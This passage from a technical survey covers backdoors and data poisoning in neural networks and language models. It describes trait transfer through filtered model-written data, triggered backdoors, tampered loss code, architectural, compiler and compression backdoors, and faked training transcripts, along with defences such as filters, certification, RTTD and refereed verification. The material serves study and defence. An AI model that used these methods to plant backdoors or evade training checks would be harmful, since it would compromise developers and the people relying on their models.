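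Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, and points out that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. The data still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another, so a buyer of model-written text can't rely on shuffling to remove the trait.

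### Traits that cross between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed traits between unrelated models using text that looks more like real training data. They told Google's Gemma-3 to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or that another language model flagged for any sign of affection for it. A typical remaining example converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

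They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest and asked it 50 variants of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often the poisoned model named it after a random tenth of the data was removed, and after each of two stronger defences. One defence used a language model as a judge that knew the target and the attack method, and the other used a language model to rewrite every answer.

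| Target named (%) | Random removal | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

Every answer came from the biased teacher, except in experiments that deliberately mixed in clean data. In a test of different mixtures, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack's success therefore depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, contrary to the results for ordinary triggers. Adding clean data would weaken this attack, which mainly concerns developers who get most of their fine-tuning data from one supplier.

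### Backdoors whose trigger is not in the data

Draganov and colleagues also made the trait depend on a trigger. They had Gemma-3 rephrase prompts as an admirer of Reagan and, separately, answer them as an admirer of Catholicism. After filtering out references to both, they mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on the mixture named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan, although the filters had removed his name from the training data. The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger, worked much worse.

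In the bank's case, a search for suspicious amounts might find the many loans ending in 137, but in this attack the trigger exists only as a connection the model infers between a writing style and a person. Draganov and colleagues describe related datasets by Betley and colleagues, which also look harmless. In one, facts about Hitler lead a model to adopt his persona. A judge told about the attack caught every poisoned example in that dataset, so not all attacks of this kind evade filters.

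In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to optimise poisoned text so that a model trained on it gives a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appears in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. This watermark, planted through data alone, was meant to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. A clean model would pass the owner's test by chance less than once in 10⁵⁵ tries. That guarantee covers only the test, and a developer might still notice the altered text.

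### Filters and records of origin

Filters work well against attacks that leave recognisable traces. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, two basic filters, one based on word counts and one on a language model, caught every example containing the trigger word "BadMagick". But they caught at most 5.1% of the Phantom Transfer examples, and the best-informed version caught 5.8%. They also wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they were hardly better than chance at finding the poison.

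A filter for web text has to catch almost all of the poison to be useful. If it catches 90%, an attacker who needs 250 documents can publish 2,500. Rewriting the text with a language model may help against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Poison in ordinary prose, which worked best on Hu and colleagues' agents, might therefore survive rewriting.

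A buyer of model-written text could also look for hidden instructions behind it before training. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovers the instruction that the teacher model received from the text it wrote, even when that text fails to change the student. The method may be less useful if the seller gave the teacher its trait by fine-tuning, since there would be no instruction to recover.

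Records of where data came from can help even when the text looks innocent, but a signed record that a document came from a respectable news site doesn't show who wrote the comments below the article. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Even discarding every page with a comment section would remove only about 3.4% of the pages in their sample. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress could also make the attack much harder.

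Discarding the open web altogether is far less practical. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open dataset for language models, and Wikipedia only 0.067%. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, too, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text. A bank can train a loan classifier on its own records, but a company can hardly write enough text to train a large language model.

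### Guarantees against a limited number of examples

Certified defences come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change an answer. One approach splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, as long as adding it doesn't move other examples between parts. If the winning answer leads by more than 2r votes, r poisoned examples can't overturn it, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

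Protecting a large language model this way would mean replacing it with hundreds of much smaller ones. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest 2025 model into 501 parts would leave about 519 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per weight, each model could have about 26 million weights instead of 13 billion, and every question would have to go to all 501 models.

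Other methods use a single model and calculate how much an attacker could change the result of training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers both small changes to the data and arbitrary changes to a few examples, and assumes the attacker knows everything about the training process. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify a model trained in the standard way if and only if no permitted attack would succeed.

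*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first guarantees of this kind for generated text, including an agent's tool calls. All such guarantees depend on a limit on poisoning that the user has to choose. If the user assumes at most 50 poisoned examples and the attacker supplies 51, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Whether data alone can plant a keyed backdoor

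These experiments show that poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when the machines and code are trusted. Most of these backdoors are not keyed, since anyone who learns the trigger, such as "137" or a certain file path, can use them. An attacker might try to plant a keyed backdoor by poisoning the data with correctly signed examples, hoping the model learns to check signatures.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on this approach. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, and honest training on S produces a model whose backdoor follows V on new inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples of their own can learn V by running the same training and checking which inputs set off the resulting backdoor. So if V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the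 backdoor this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by its own secret number, added the products and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new inputs.

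The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get before an attack. To get them, Kaneko searched the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but usually failed when ten strings had to appear together.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every keyed backdoor. It shows that an attacker can't hide the trigger rule from a defender with enough examples, but if the trigger is a valid digital signature, knowing how to check signatures doesn't let anyone make one. If training could learn a signature check from examples, the defender could learn it too and still be unable to set off the backdoor. Current training methods seem unlikely to learn such a check, since they failed on Kaneko's much simpler hard rule. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a key, or address whether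 a defender can detect that a backdoor exists.

No one seems to have published a proof that data alone can plant an undetectable keyed backdoor. Kaneko (October 2026) finds that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something else, such as the random coins or direct changes to the weights.

Two obstacles make it harder to prove that a backdoor is undetectable when the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the random coins. Honest random numbers follow a known distribution, so an attacker can prove that tampered ones look the same, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of honest loan records or web pages. The backdoor would also have to work for most of the random coins the user might draw. These obstacles may explain why no such proof exists, but they don't rule one out.

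## Starting weights, code and tools supplied by others

Suppose the bank trains its classifier on its own servers, using only its own loan records. It will probably still download the training program, the network's architecture and the software that prepares the finished model for use, and it may start from another company's weights. Anyone who supplies one of these can plant a backdoor without access to the bank's machines or data.

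| What the user takes from others | When it enters | What the user would have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Before training | Millions or billions of numbers, or evidence of how someone produced them |
| Training code | During training | Every function that affects the weights, including those in libraries |
| Architecture | Before training; it stays in the finished model | Every operation and connection in the network |
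| Compiler | After training | The compiled machine code |
| Compression tool | After training | The tool, and the compressed model as well as the original |

Trusted machines run a doctored program exactly as its author wrote it, so trusted compute and data alone stop none of these attacks.

### Starting weights

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether an unsuspecting user who adapts a backdoored model can inherit its backdoor. They adapted a backdoored detector for American traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept its convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

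They also made stronger versions of the American detector by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond only to the trigger by a fixed factor.

| Swedish detector built from | Accuracy, clean signs (%) | Accuracy, signs with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American detector | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored detector | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored detector, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
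| Backdoored detector, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from the version strengthened 20 times, which is 25 points less accurate than the honest detector on signs with the trigger. It is also 4.4 points less accurate on clean signs, but a user without an honest detector to compare it with would hardly notice. The plain backdoor had a much smaller effect.

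Training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place because training changes a weight only if the change would affect the error on the current examples. If a neuron in an image model outputs zero on every clean image, its weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't correct them. In practice, backdoor neurons often respond slightly to clean images, so fine-tuning may slowly remove the backdoor.

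In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on a small set of Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded gradually, while one that the attacker had written directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the Belgian images.

Fine-tuning also weakened Sparse Backdoor in some tests, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls the effect too inconsistent to rely on. Sparse Backdoor changes only the fully connected layers, so replacing those layers, as in the Swedish experiment, would remove it completely. It would not remove the BadNets backdoor, whose trigger-detecting neurons are in the convolutional layers. A user who doesn't know where a backdoor might be would have to discard all the weights to be sure of removing it from them.

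Few users of large language models can afford to do that, because they would have to repeat the pretraining. Hu and colleagues' largest agents kept their backdoor through all the clean fine-tuning that turned them from raw pretrained models into agents. Most users change a published model less than that, so such a backdoor would probably survive their fine-tuning too. But most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared. In both experiments, the attacker could only poison text. A dishonest supplier of weights has more control and can check before publication whether the backdoor survives typical fine-tuning.

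### Training code

Training programs express the model's error on a batch as a single number, the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that calculates the loss. Their code makes copies of the current examples, adds a trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and returns

L = a × (error on the user's task) + b × (error on the attacker's task).

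The rest of the program then trains the model on both tasks. The attacker never sees the user's data or the finished model, so can't choose good values of a and b in advance. The code calculates them during training by comparing how the two errors change with the model's weights. The doctored examples exist only briefly in memory, so the stored dataset remains clean.

| User's task | Trigger | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy with attack (%) | Success on attacker's task (%) |
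|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3 | 65.3 | 99 |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1 | 68.9 | 99 |
| Rating film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4 | 91.3 | 98 |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | 87.3 | 86.9 | 62 |

In the film experiment, the model rated reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, even when they were harshly negative. The trigger was his name, which reviewers had already written, so the attacker didn't need to alter any reviews. In the last experiment, the pixel made a model that counts faces identify which of four people was in the photo.

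Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added a third error term that hid the trigger from the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Most users in this situation would not run such a detector anyway, because it is meant for models trained by strangers or on untrusted data.

A programmer who read the loss code could find this attack. But machine-learning projects combine code from dozens of contributors, and automated tests may not catch the attack. In 2020, the tests in three of the most popular code collections for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The tampered code also needs extra time and memory, but a user would notice this only if they knew how much the original code needs.

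Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence based on the computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. Their attack has to run the model on the doctored copies, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would check the honest graph once and sign it, and the program would compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step. The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the signed graph. An attacker who controls the rest of the program could delete the comparison or write a backdoor into the weights at the end of the run.

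A tampered loss teaches the model through examples, so, like poisoned data, it probably can't teach a model to check digital signatures.

### Architecture

A backdoor in the architecture doesn't have to be learned. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a direct connection from the input image to a layer near the end of an image classifier. A fixed calculation in this connection produces almost zero for ordinary images and a very large number if part of the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard. The large number outweighs what the other layers have computed. Training can't change this calculation because it contains no weights.

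They then tested what happens when a cautious user discards all of the supplier's weights, starts again from random ones and trains on a different dataset, here photos of 12 celebrities. This removed a backdoor planted through poisoned data and another written directly into the weights. The architectural backdoor survived and reduced accuracy on photos with the checkerboard to the level of guessing. One network identified every such photo as Will Smith. The attacker couldn't have chosen him, since the result depended on weights that didn't exist when the attacker designed the architecture.

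*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* by Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) overcame this restriction by building a NAND gate from addition, subtraction and a function that returns a number's sign. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, so an attacker can combine them to detect any chosen trigger and make the network give any chosen answer. The gates contain no weights either, so the backdoor is certain to survive retraining.

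In principle, the gates could also check a digital signature. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor already works as an extra component in the network's definition. The supplier of an architecture could therefore hold the only key to a backdoor in a model that the user trained from random weights, on trusted machines, with clean data and untampered random numbers.

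A reviewer can look for an architectural backdoor by checking for a path from input to output that bypasses all trainable weights. Without such a path, training might cancel the backdoor's effect. The reviewer can also use software to find components whose output hardly varies, since a trigger detector is inactive on ordinary inputs. But many networks without backdoors also have connections that skip layers, and a list of a network's standard building blocks doesn't show gates made of plain arithmetic.

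In tests by Langford and colleagues, machine-learning developers recognised these backdoors in only 37% of cases. When asked to choose between two versions of a model, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, and coding style influenced their choice more than the backdoor did. Language models were better at finding the backdoors. A difference from the published design doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because even the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's own collection differs slightly from the one in the original paper.

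A user who needs only a small network could avoid most of this work by writing the architecture from a textbook description. The bank's engineers could probably do this for a loan classifier.

Companies also scan published models automatically. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face in six months and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. These issues include every kind of unsafe or suspicious content, and only some of the flagged models contained structures resembling architectural backdoors. Nobody has publicly shown that any of those structures responds to a trigger.

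### Requests that share a batch

An architectural backdoor can also affect other users' answers. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on that user's request, but Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) broke this separation in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by adding a few operations to language models. An attacker whose request begins with a secret phrase can then receive a copy of the answer to another user in the same batch, or replace that answer with their own.

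They also made models repeat the victim's question in the answer, so that an attacker who stole the answer would get the question too. With the layer that worked best in each of three models, this succeeded in 88%, 99% and 100% of tests. The attacker can't choose whose requests share a batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person.

Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that can prove that a network has no such leaks without knowing the trigger. It numbers the users and labels every value in the computation with the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose requests could have affected it. If a value from user 3 is added to one from user 7, the sum gets the labels 3 and 7. When an output has two different labels, one user's request may have influenced another user's answer.

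The checker proved 361 of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face free of leaks and found unintended leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the rest. Each proof holds only for the input size tested and assumes that the compiler is trustworthy. The checker can't find a backdoor that changes only the answer the attacker receives, such as one that approves the attacker for a bad loan.

### Compilers

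A compiler translates a network into instructions for a particular processor, and a compiler that has been tampered with can add a backdoor to a clean model. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with ImpNet. According to Childress and colleagues, ImpNet inserts a trigger detector into the intermediate representation, the form the network takes between its original definition and machine code. The detector responds only to very specific patterns of bits in the input, so ordinary accuracy doesn't change. Küchler and colleagues describe the result as black-box undetectable.

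The backdoor exists only in the compiled version, so someone who inspects the original weights and architecture will not find it. They would have to work out what the machine code does. Childress and colleagues also describe tampered export tools that added dormant branches to clean networks while saving them to a file.

Reading the compiler's source code may not be enough either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that a tampered compiler can detect when it is compiling a new copy of itself and insert the same tampering there. The new compiler then contains the backdoor even though its source code is clean.

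The bank could guard against such a compiler by running important loan applications through both the compiled model and the original. An application that triggered the backdoor would produce two different answers. Running both models roughly doubles the computation, and the software that runs the original must not depend on the same compiler.

### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and makes the model run faster. Langford and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues, who planted backdoors through this step.

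To see how rounding could do this, suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. Rounding to two decimal places changes each weight by at most 0.005. These errors usually mostly cancel, and the sum changes by about 0.3. But an attacker who chose the weights could make nearly all the errors push the sum in the same direction on one input, changing it by almost 50. The compressed model would then behave abnormally on that input even though the original would not, so a user should test the version they intend to use.

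If the user trained the weights independently of the attacker, a compression tool that hasn't been tampered with can't create such a backdoor, because it applies a fixed rule to weights that don't depend on the attacker's key. The risk comes from downloaded weights or a tampered tool.

Compression can leak information between users' requests even when nobody has tampered with it. The leaks in the 269 models came from a method that sets the rounding scale for each batch from the smallest and largest values across all the users' requests. Suppose one user's values lie between −1 and 1. With 256 levels, the rounding step is about 0.008. If another request in the batch contains the value 100, the step grows to about 0.4, and the first user's answer becomes less precise. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be difficult to exploit.

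### What a signature proves

Gu and colleagues recommend that model repositories require digital signatures. The publisher signs a short fingerprint of the model file, and a valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's signing key signed that exact file.

Checking the publisher's signature protects against an outsider who replaces the file on a server or during the download. A checksum on the download page is weaker, because someone who can edit the page can replace the checksum along with the link. Langford and colleagues mention an attack on Hugging Face in which attackers registered names that earlier models had used, so programs that loaded a model by name could receive the attackers' version. Users who checked signatures against the original publisher's key would have noticed the substitution.

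Like a checksum, a signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. Snoogle can validly sign its backdoored loan classifier, and an honest publisher may unknowingly sign a backdoored model if an attacker has changed the publisher's training program.

Signatures also stop being useful when someone converts the model to another format, since the new file has a different fingerprint. Such conversions are common. Gu and colleagues found scripts for converting Caffe Model Zoo models for at least six other systems. Küchler and colleagues consider third parties who convert or re-upload models the main risk for architectural backdoors. A user can avoid relying on these third parties by downloading the signed original and converting it with a trusted tool.

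A provenance record is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines a standard form for these records. For a model, the record could list fingerprints of the data, code and starting weights, the random seed, and the system that ran the training. In late 2022, PyTorch's developers discovered that attackers had compromised a component of its test releases. A company with good records could quickly identify which of its models it had trained with an affected version. But a record is only as reliable as whoever signs it, and a dishonest provider could list a clean program after running a different one.

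### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds let a user check part of a provenance record by repeating the work. If several independent groups compile the same source code with the same tools and one group's file differs from the rest, that group's tools or machine may have changed it. The bank could use this method for its training libraries and compiler, and for converting or compressing a model, as long as these steps involve no randomness. Training is harder to reproduce because graphics processors differ.

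The groups should not all use the same compiled copy of a compiler. If that copy contains Thompson's kind of backdoor, they will all produce the same tampered file and find no difference. Starting from unrelated compilers makes this much less likely.

Every honest group will also reproduce any architectural backdoor or tampered loss function in the published source code. Repeating the training with several providers has the same limitation, and Jia and colleagues explicitly say that their method is not meant to detect backdoors in architectures, software or hardware. Somebody still has to read the source code, but users can share that work, because reproducible builds let each user confirm that they are running the version the reviewers read.

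## Checking training done on rented machines

A company that has reviewed its data and code still needs a machine to train the model, and the computation grows quickly with the model's size. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. With 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, a model with ten times as many weights takes a hundred times as much computation to train.

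In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained a 41-billion-weight model on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors, each performing about 627 trillion operations per second. The table gives estimates of how long that server would take to train models of different sizes from scratch at the same speed.

| Weights | Training text (tokens) | Time on one eight-processor server |
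|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 2.4 hours |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 47 days |
| 41 billion | 820 billion | 15 months |

The first figure is optimistic, because small models use such processors less efficiently.

Fine-tuning takes far less hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the network adds to them. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion weights, using a single A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary step on one example takes at most about a quarter of a second, so 10,000 steps take less than an hour. The bank's loan classifier uses only a few columns of numbers and would train on an office computer.

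The 47-day job uses about 9,000 processor-hours, which would cost $45,000 at an assumed rent of $5 an hour. If the server's purchase price equalled two years of continuous rent, a company that ran one such job a year would need more than 15 years to recover the price in saved rent, and the hardware would be obsolete long before then. An owner also has to pay for staff, cooling and electricity, and the eight processors draw about 7.7 kilowatts during training.

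The bank can therefore train its loan classifier in-house, but it will probably rent machines if it wants to train a language model to read applicants' letters. It then has to check whether the provider ran the job as ordered.

### Repeating parts of the run on other clouds

Jia and colleagues designed a check for clients that have little computing power of their own but can use several cloud providers. They call it RTTD, short for "Replicate Training To Detect". It works as follows:

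1. The client divides the run into parts of k training steps and sends the first part to a primary server, along with the data, program, settings and starting weights.
2. The primary server returns the new weights after each part, and the client sends them back as the starting point for the next one.
3. For some parts, chosen at random, the client also sends the same job to other providers' servers.
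4. The client measures how much the returned models differ and checks whether the primary server's model fits in with the honest ones.

Honest servers return slightly different models because they use different random seeds and hardware. The client therefore looks for a group of models that differ from each other by similar, small amounts. With 16 servers, there are 120 pairs of models. If the client assumes that eight servers are honest, 28 of these pairs consist of two honest models. The client sorts the 120 differences by size, finds the 28 consecutive differences that vary least, and tests statistically whether the primary server's model differs from seven others by similar amounts.

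Comparing weights directly proved unsafe, because an attacker could keep them close to the starting point by lowering the learning rate. Jia and colleagues instead used Zest, which compares networks' behaviour. It hides random pieces of some reference images, records each network's answers, and fits simple linear models to find which pieces affect those answers. Zest treats two networks as similar if the same pieces affect both networks' answers.

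In each of 15 experiments, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones trained image classifiers. Each malicious server planted a different backdoor, using variants of five attacks that included BadNets. RTTD judged 239 of the 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The detailed results show that it caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one honest one. The abstract instead describes the 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified.

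Attackers who knew the method could train their models to imitate a clean one on Zest's reference images. This made their models more similar to the clean one, but never as similar as two honestly trained models are to each other. RTTD also gave correct results for five servers that fine-tuned a language model to classify news articles. But Zest works only for classifiers, so a client training a model to write text would need another measure of similarity.

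### The number of providers and the cost

The statistical test needed at least six honest servers to be more than 95% accurate. RTTD can work with as few as three servers, two of them honest, but the honest servers then form only one pair, so there is no group to look for. Jia and colleagues address this by sending the same job to each server five times and treating the 15 results as if they came from 15 servers. In their experiment, this exposed the one malicious server.

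Running m parts of k steps each on n servers instead of one adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps. In one of the image runs, which had 45 parts, repeating five parts on two extra servers adds 22% to the computation, and repeating them on 15 extra servers adds 167%. The three-server version needs 15 copies of each repeated part, which adds 156%, so a client can't minimize both the number of providers and the added computation. Every provider that repeats a part also receives the training data, which a bank might not be allowed to share so widely.

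RTTD assumes that the providers don't collude. If several malicious servers return the same backdoored model, their models form a separate tight group. The client could mistake this group for the honest one if it contains at least as many models.

The experiments didn't include keyed backdoors. Zest compares models by their answers to queries, so a backdoor's signature check would not affect the comparison. The client might still notice the extra components, because it had specified the network's architecture.

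Sparse Backdoor changes only existing weights and might also leave Zest's measurements nearly unchanged, at least in the networks where it hardly affects accuracy. But RTTD gives the client copies of the weights from before and after each part of training, and the client could compare them to look for the planted direction.

### How likely a spot check is to find tampering

Suppose the client repeats each part with a probability of one in ten and always recognises tampering in the parts it repeats. If the provider tampers with 20 parts, the chance that the client repeats at least one of them is

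1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If the provider tampers with a single part, the chance of catching it is only 10%. Backdoors learned from poisoned examples usually take many training steps, but a provider can plant Sparse Backdoor, or otherwise edit the weights, in a single step.

Jia and colleagues argue that a model tends to forget a backdoor unless the attacker reinforces it. They add that the provider can't easily wait until the end of training to plant one, since it doesn't know how many parts remain. But it may be able to guess, because training programs often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. The client should therefore always repeat the last part of training, and then use the weights it has checked instead of a copy that the provider sends later.

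Checking only the last part of the run doesn't help if the provider planted a backdoor earlier and it survived further training, as the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents did. To have a 95% chance of catching a single edit anywhere in the run, the client would have to repeat 95% of the parts.

Spot checks deter a provider from attacking many clients more than from attacking one. If the provider makes one edit in each of 50 clients' models, and each client repeats a tenth of its training run, the chance that at least one client catches an edit is 99.5%. If the provider edits only one client's model, its chance of being caught is 10%.

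### Training transcripts

The provider could also keep a record of the whole run for an auditor to check afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a record that contains the training code and settings, the sequence of data batches, and periodic snapshots of the weights. An auditor picks two successive snapshots, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later snapshot. If the provider wants to keep its data and weights secret, the check can run on a computer that cannot communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage.

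*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed transcripts of this kind to let a model's owner show that it had done the training. The scheme's security rested on experiments suggesting that faking a transcript would take a thief as much work as training the model. For a client worried about backdoors, the danger is instead that a provider trains a backdoored model in private and then fakes an honest-looking transcript that ends with that model.

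*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that faking proof of training can take much less computation than training itself. Earlier fakes were hard to reproduce or worked only against weakened versions of the check, so a verifier could stop them by changing the check's settings. The paper's fakes worked across different settings. It also concludes that designing a provably robust check of this kind requires a better understanding of deep-learning optimisation.

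The auditor has to accept small differences between its own result and the recorded one, and a cheat can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the auditor accepts any result within 0.01 of the recorded snapshot. The cheat draws a straight line from random weights to the backdoored model, records 1,000 points along it as snapshots, each less than 0.01 from the next, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor repeats the training between any two consecutive snapshots, the weights hardly move, so the result is within 0.01 of the second snapshot. A sensible auditor would reject such a learning rate, but the example shows that limiting the error in each section does not limit the total error.

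Choi and colleagues use another clue to check which data a provider trained on. A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so a snapshot should do unusually well on the batches that came right before it. They report that their protocol, which includes this test, caught all attacks on proof-of-learning known in 2023. The test helps confirm that the provider used the client's examples, but the client can't use it to find secret poisoned examples, because it doesn't have them to test.

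A transcript must also start from weights that the client supplied or can generate itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust that would license training data, describes a developer who trains first on private data and then on the trust's data. Even if a transcript of only the second stage is accurate, the final model could contain a backdoor planted in the first.

### Rounding and recomputation with a referee

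An auditor needs a tolerance because different machines can produce different numbers even when the training is done honestly. Computers round after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real processors keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, and different types of processor group the additions differently.

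These differences are tiny at first, but a dishonest provider can make them add up to more than they would by chance. Suppose a check allows each weight an error of 0.0001 per step. Random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.003 over 1,000 steps. A provider that always shifted the weight in the same direction could move it by 0.1, as long as training didn't push it back.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports removing the differences between training results on three types of Nvidia processor. Its method is to train with more digits than the result needs and round after intermediate computations, which removes most small differences. Rounding doesn't help when a value is close to a boundary, since one processor may compute 0.4999 and another 0.5001, which round to 0 and 1. So the trainer tells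 the auditor which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With this method, different processors produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. GPT-2 is less than a hundredth the size of a 13-billion-weight model.

Exact reproduction also lets providers check each other with little help from the client. *Verde* (2025) combines a library of operations that give the same result on different hardware with a procedure called refereed delegation:

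1. At least two providers run the whole job and save fingerprints of the weights along the way.
2. If their final fingerprints match, the client accepts the model.
3. If they differ, a referee compares the fingerprints from halfway through the run. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee continues halving until it finds the first step on which the providers disagree. In a run of 90,000 steps, this takes 17 comparisons.
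4. The referee finds the first disputed operation within that step, computes it and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The client needs only one honest provider, compared with six for RTTD's statistical test, and the method catches even a single edit to the weights. However, the client has to pay for at least two complete runs.

If all the providers return the same backdoored model, there is no dispute and the client accepts the model. *Verde* therefore calls for a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude. It also warns that providers may share faults, for instance because they rent from the same data centre. Two companies hired by the client could then depend on the same data centre staff. An honest provider also needs an incentive to take part in disputes.

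### Cryptographic proofs of training

A provider could instead prove mathematically that it carried out the training, so the client would not need an honest second provider. The usual method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes short commitments to the data and weights, so that it can't change them later.
2. It translates every operation of a training step into equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime.
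3. It produces a proof that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or weights.
4. The client checks the proof, usually within seconds.

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. The provider can use the sumcheck protocol to prove the value of a sum with 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of nearly 17 million terms (2²⁴) takes 24 rounds. In each round, the client sends a random number and the provider must give an answer that fits its earlier ones. The client would almost certainly catch a provider that started with a false total. For functions that aren't sums or products, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

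According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to a single request, because it takes a long time, often involves randomness, and must track a changing state. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that the proof must account for every intermediate value. The proof also replaces the short numbers that AI processors handle well with numbers of up to about 256 bits.

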